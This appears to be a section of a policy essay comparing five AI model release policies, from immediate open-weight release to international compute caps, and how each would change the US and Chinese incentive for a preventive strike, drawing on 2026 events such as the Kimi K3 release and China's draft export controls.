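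## How would different release policies change the incentive to strike?

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 set off an American debate over open weights, and one of the main disputes was whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Companies and the American and Chinese governments took positions on release, mostly for reasons unrelated to war.

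### What companies and governments wanted in 2026

More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They argue that open weights strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that modified versions of a released model are difficult to trace or reverse. But they oppose banning open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

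Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority. He says that whether the models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this fear, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. His second fear is misuse and misaligned AI, and he thinks open weights may make both more dangerous. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. He would rather keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation,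 and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei is right that publishing a Chinese model adds little to China's own military strength. But publication is relevant to the fear of permanent Chinese superiority if the model is China's best, because the United States would then have it too. This doesn't apply if China publishes its second-best model and keeps the best one secret.

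Both camps have commercial interests. Developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the letter earn money when customers run open models on their chips.

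The American government has so far done little to restrict Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered in 2025 whether to add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using their technology without a licence. In July 2026 officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings. By November they were discussing a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Hess (2026) wrote in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that American open models are reportedly exempt from the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. If so, the review leaves out the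 models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

China's position is also unsettled. In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), Xi urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and he closed with a call to guard against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and did not, so it evidently found the risk acceptable. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might change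 its mind.

According to The Wire China, news broke nine days before the speech that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. By August, Beijing appeared to be settling on three tiers, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

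On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exporting tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of those that find security flaws. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. But the change may be small. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that open-source exports would get simplified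 licences.

Neither the July letter nor Amodei's reply discusses preventive war, and the letter doesn't mention China (Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, 2026). The reported aims of American and Chinese policy are to limit theft, cyberattacks, loss of control and dependence on the other country. CNAS has published on both open weights and military strikes, but in separate works. The comparison of policies below is therefore inferred from the theory of preventive war.

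### What export controls can do after publication

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 (R Street, *Model Panic*). The US government soon withdrew the order, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin the Shenzhen city government issued on 6 July.

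A government can therefore cut off a closed model within hours, but not a published one. Past and proposed rules reflect this. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration later abandoned the rule. China's draft also exempts technology that is already public. Under it, China could stop Z.ai from exporting a successor to GLM-5.3 but could not retrieve GLM-5.3, which is already published.

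Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, since a country needs them to run many copies of a model and to train a better one. Sanctions can also make it harder for the publisher to pay for its next model. Neither measure does much to stop a small group that already has a suitable server from running the published model.

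American chip controls slow Chinese training but also encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights, which complicates the controls' effect on the incentive to strike. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders say leaves the country about two years behind. Webster notes that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve those users. The controls reduce Washington's fear that China will overtake the United States, but they give Beijing more reason to fear an American monopoly and would make any American weights it received less useful.

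### Five policies compared

The table shows how five release policies would affect the incentive to strike, assuming that the leading state adopts the policy and that its rival believes the state will stick to it.

| Policy | Expected power shift | What a strike could achieve | Deadline that invites attack | Whom it newly equips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release of frontier models | Smaller, but unequal chips still matter | Much less once the weights are public | The end of each training run | Anyone with the hardware, including criminals |
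| Release after a fixed delay | Smaller if the delay is shorter than the rival's lag | Much less, but only after the delay | Each announced release date | The same people, later |
| Release only below a capability threshold | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged for the strongest models | None on a calendar | Mainly small firms and weaker states |
| Hosted access for foreign governments | Smaller while access lasts | More, because it also cuts off the foreign users | Any expected cutoff | Governments that the host selects |
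| Agreement limiting development or release | Smaller if everyone complies | Little change, though inspections may reveal targets | Expiry, or notice of withdrawal | Nobody |

Immediate release of frontier models does the most to reduce the power shift, and it also makes a country harder to disable by force. The July letter's warning about single points of failure concerned breaches and faults, but a missile strike could exploit the same weakness. If a country's hospitals and ministries all use one company's closed model, an attacker can interrupt their work by destroying that company's data centres. Hospitals and ministries that have the weights can move to other machines, provided they can find enough chips.

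Immediate release gives defenders no head start, which worries Amodei, particularly in biology. Release with minimal restrictions also ranks last in the baseline case of Commey's simulations. Immediate release therefore makes sense mainly to someone who fears monopoly much more than misuse. Chinese companies come closest to this policy, but the models they release aren't good enough to end an American monopoly.

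A capability threshold has almost the opposite effects. It keeps the most dangerous models away from opportunistic attackers, which reduces the risk that a government will blame a rival for an attack by criminals or bomb a country that hosts the criminals. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release on similar grounds, as a middle way between fully open and fully closed models. But a threshold also keeps closed the models that a rival fears most. China's three tiers would make this worse for the United States, because American analysts could not test a model that Beijing kept at home but would know that Beijing thought it too sensitive to release.

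A threshold that suits the superpowers may not suit weaker states. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 23 use an existing open model for at least some of the work. A model that doesn't affect the military balance between the United States and China could still affect the balance between two of these governments. If China lowered its threshold, governments that had planned to build on its next model would have to find another one, and some would manage this better than others.

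With hosted access, a foreign government sends its requests to a model on the developer's servers and never receives the weights. The host can watch for misuse and cut off a user, which makes this the safest way to share a dangerous model with an ally. But it does little to reassure a rival, because the rival's armed forces would not send their secrets to the host's servers, and the host could end access when the rival most needed it. The June order shows how quickly access can end, even without a war. A government that relied on hosted access and expected to lose it would have a reason to act early, as Bas and Coe expect of a state whose arms supplies are about to stop.

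China's draft rules tighten control over exports of the technology itself but leave hosted access unrestricted, so Chinese companies could keep selling their services abroad. If many countries switched from downloading Chinese models to using hosted ones, they would lose access if Beijing cut it off or if someone bombed the servers. They might therefore object more strongly to an attack on Chinese data centres.

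An international agreement could reduce the power shift by slowing everyone down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement among NATO's members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. AI would still improve under the cap, because developers would find better data and methods. The signatories would raise the cap gradually as the risks became more manageable. By Powell's reasoning, this would also make war less likely than ending the cap suddenly.

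But agreements end, and Finke mainly examines how. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which include the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty, sets out conditions that would void it. Most provide only a way for a dissatisfied state to leave. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the cap. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date lets developers who expect no renewal spend the last months preparing to train at full speed. A rival that sees these preparations may expect a sudden shift.

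Finke bases the notice period on construction times. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so if an outsider began to catch up, the signatories would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Between signatories, the effect of a withdrawal notice could depend on how many chips each has. If the others can restart their projects as quickly as the signatory that is leaving, notice protects them and they have little reason to attack. If they have far fewer chips, they know they will fall behind in four months and can do little about it except strike. China would be in that position today if the United States withdrew, since it has only about a seventh of the United States' AI computing power.

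An agreement could also restrict publication but not development. This would keep dangerous models from criminals but not change the gap between the great powers, so a state that feared a rival's monopoly would have as much reason to strike as before.

No such agreement exists yet. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel doesn't limit any model, but it could help if one country suspected the other of a cyberattack that criminals had carried out with an open model. It would be useful under any of the five policies. Amodei thinks cooperation could go a little further, because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons and might accept tests before release.

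### Would a predictable delay give both a lead and reassurance?

Release after a fixed delay seems to give each side what it wants. The leading state has its best models to itself for a while, and its rival knows when it will get them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes something similar to win back users from Chinese models, but does not present it as a way to prevent war. American laboratories would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

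Delaying the release of American models would narrow the gap between the United States and China only if the delay were shorter than China's lag. If China is about seven months behind, as Finke assumes, releasing the models after three months would cut its lag to three months. If American companies waited a year, China would already have something better, and the release would benefit only countries further behind. If Raschka's estimate of two to three months is right, even a three-month delay would be too long to help China much, at least in general ability.

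A short delay before release reduces the leader's reason to attack. Suppose the leader will certainly publish, its rival has a 30 percent chance per year of catching up by itself, and a strike would stop the rival for good without affecting the release. With a six-month delay, the strike would extend the leader's monopoly on the model by only about half a month on average, and few leaders would risk a war for that. The average gain would be about two months with a one-year delay and about seven months with a two-year delay.

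The effect of a delayed release on the trailing state's incentive to attack depends on what the leader could do during the delay. Suppose a trailing government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival would use a new model to dominate it if the rival never released the model. Domination would be a loss of 100, and an attack that prevented it would have an expected loss of 8. If the rival promises immediate release, the trailing government will hold back as long as it sees at least a 60 percent chance that the rival will keep its word. Now suppose the rival promises release after six months, and there is a 25 percent chance that six months alone with the model would be enough for domination. The required level of trust rises to 80 percent. If the delay is a year and the chance that a year is enough is 50 percent, the trailing government will attack even if it trusts its rival completely, because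 waiting would have an expected loss of 10.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the policy. The more the delay helps a leader that wants to dominate, the less it reassures the rival. A predictable delay can provide both a useful lead and reassurance only if the lead has a use that does not threaten the rival. The best example is finding and repairing security flaws, as with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. A few months may be long enough to fix many such flaws but too short to overturn the balance between two nuclear-armed states.

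That could change if AI progress accelerates. At the doubling time Mozilla estimates, a model released after a six-month delay can handle tasks a little under half as long as the newest model can. If the doubling time halved, the released model could handle tasks less than a quarter as long. A delay that was harmless when the leader announced it might therefore become threatening, and the leader would have to keep shortening it to provide the same reassurance.

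A more serious objection is that a reliable release schedule reassures the rival while it lasts but makes the first missed date far more alarming. Suppose the rival thinks that one new model in twenty would be decisive in a war. It expects the leader to withhold every decisive model because of the power-shift problem, and one in ten of the others because of safety problems or commercial pressure. If a release date passes without a release, the rival should raise its estimate that this model is decisive from 5 percent to about 34 percent. If the leader had never had a schedule and usually withheld half of its ordinary models, the rival's estimate would rise only to about 10 percent. The missed date may also come just as the rival is losing its last chance to attack.

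The Manhattan Institute's safety condition would make a missed release date harder to interpret. An independent evaluation could give the leader an innocent reason to withhold a model, but the model might have failed because it was very good at hacking or weapons design, which would also frighten a rival. The leader could explain which test the model failed, though the rival would have to take much of the explanation on trust.

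The leader could make its promise to release the weights harder to break by depositing encrypted copies with several neutral governments, which would jointly hold the key and publish the weights on the agreed date. This would come close to a foreclosure guarantee, because the leader could no longer stop the release by itself. However, the weights could be stolen from more places, and the rival could not be sure until the release that the encrypted file contained the right model. The leader could also build a stronger model and never deposit it.
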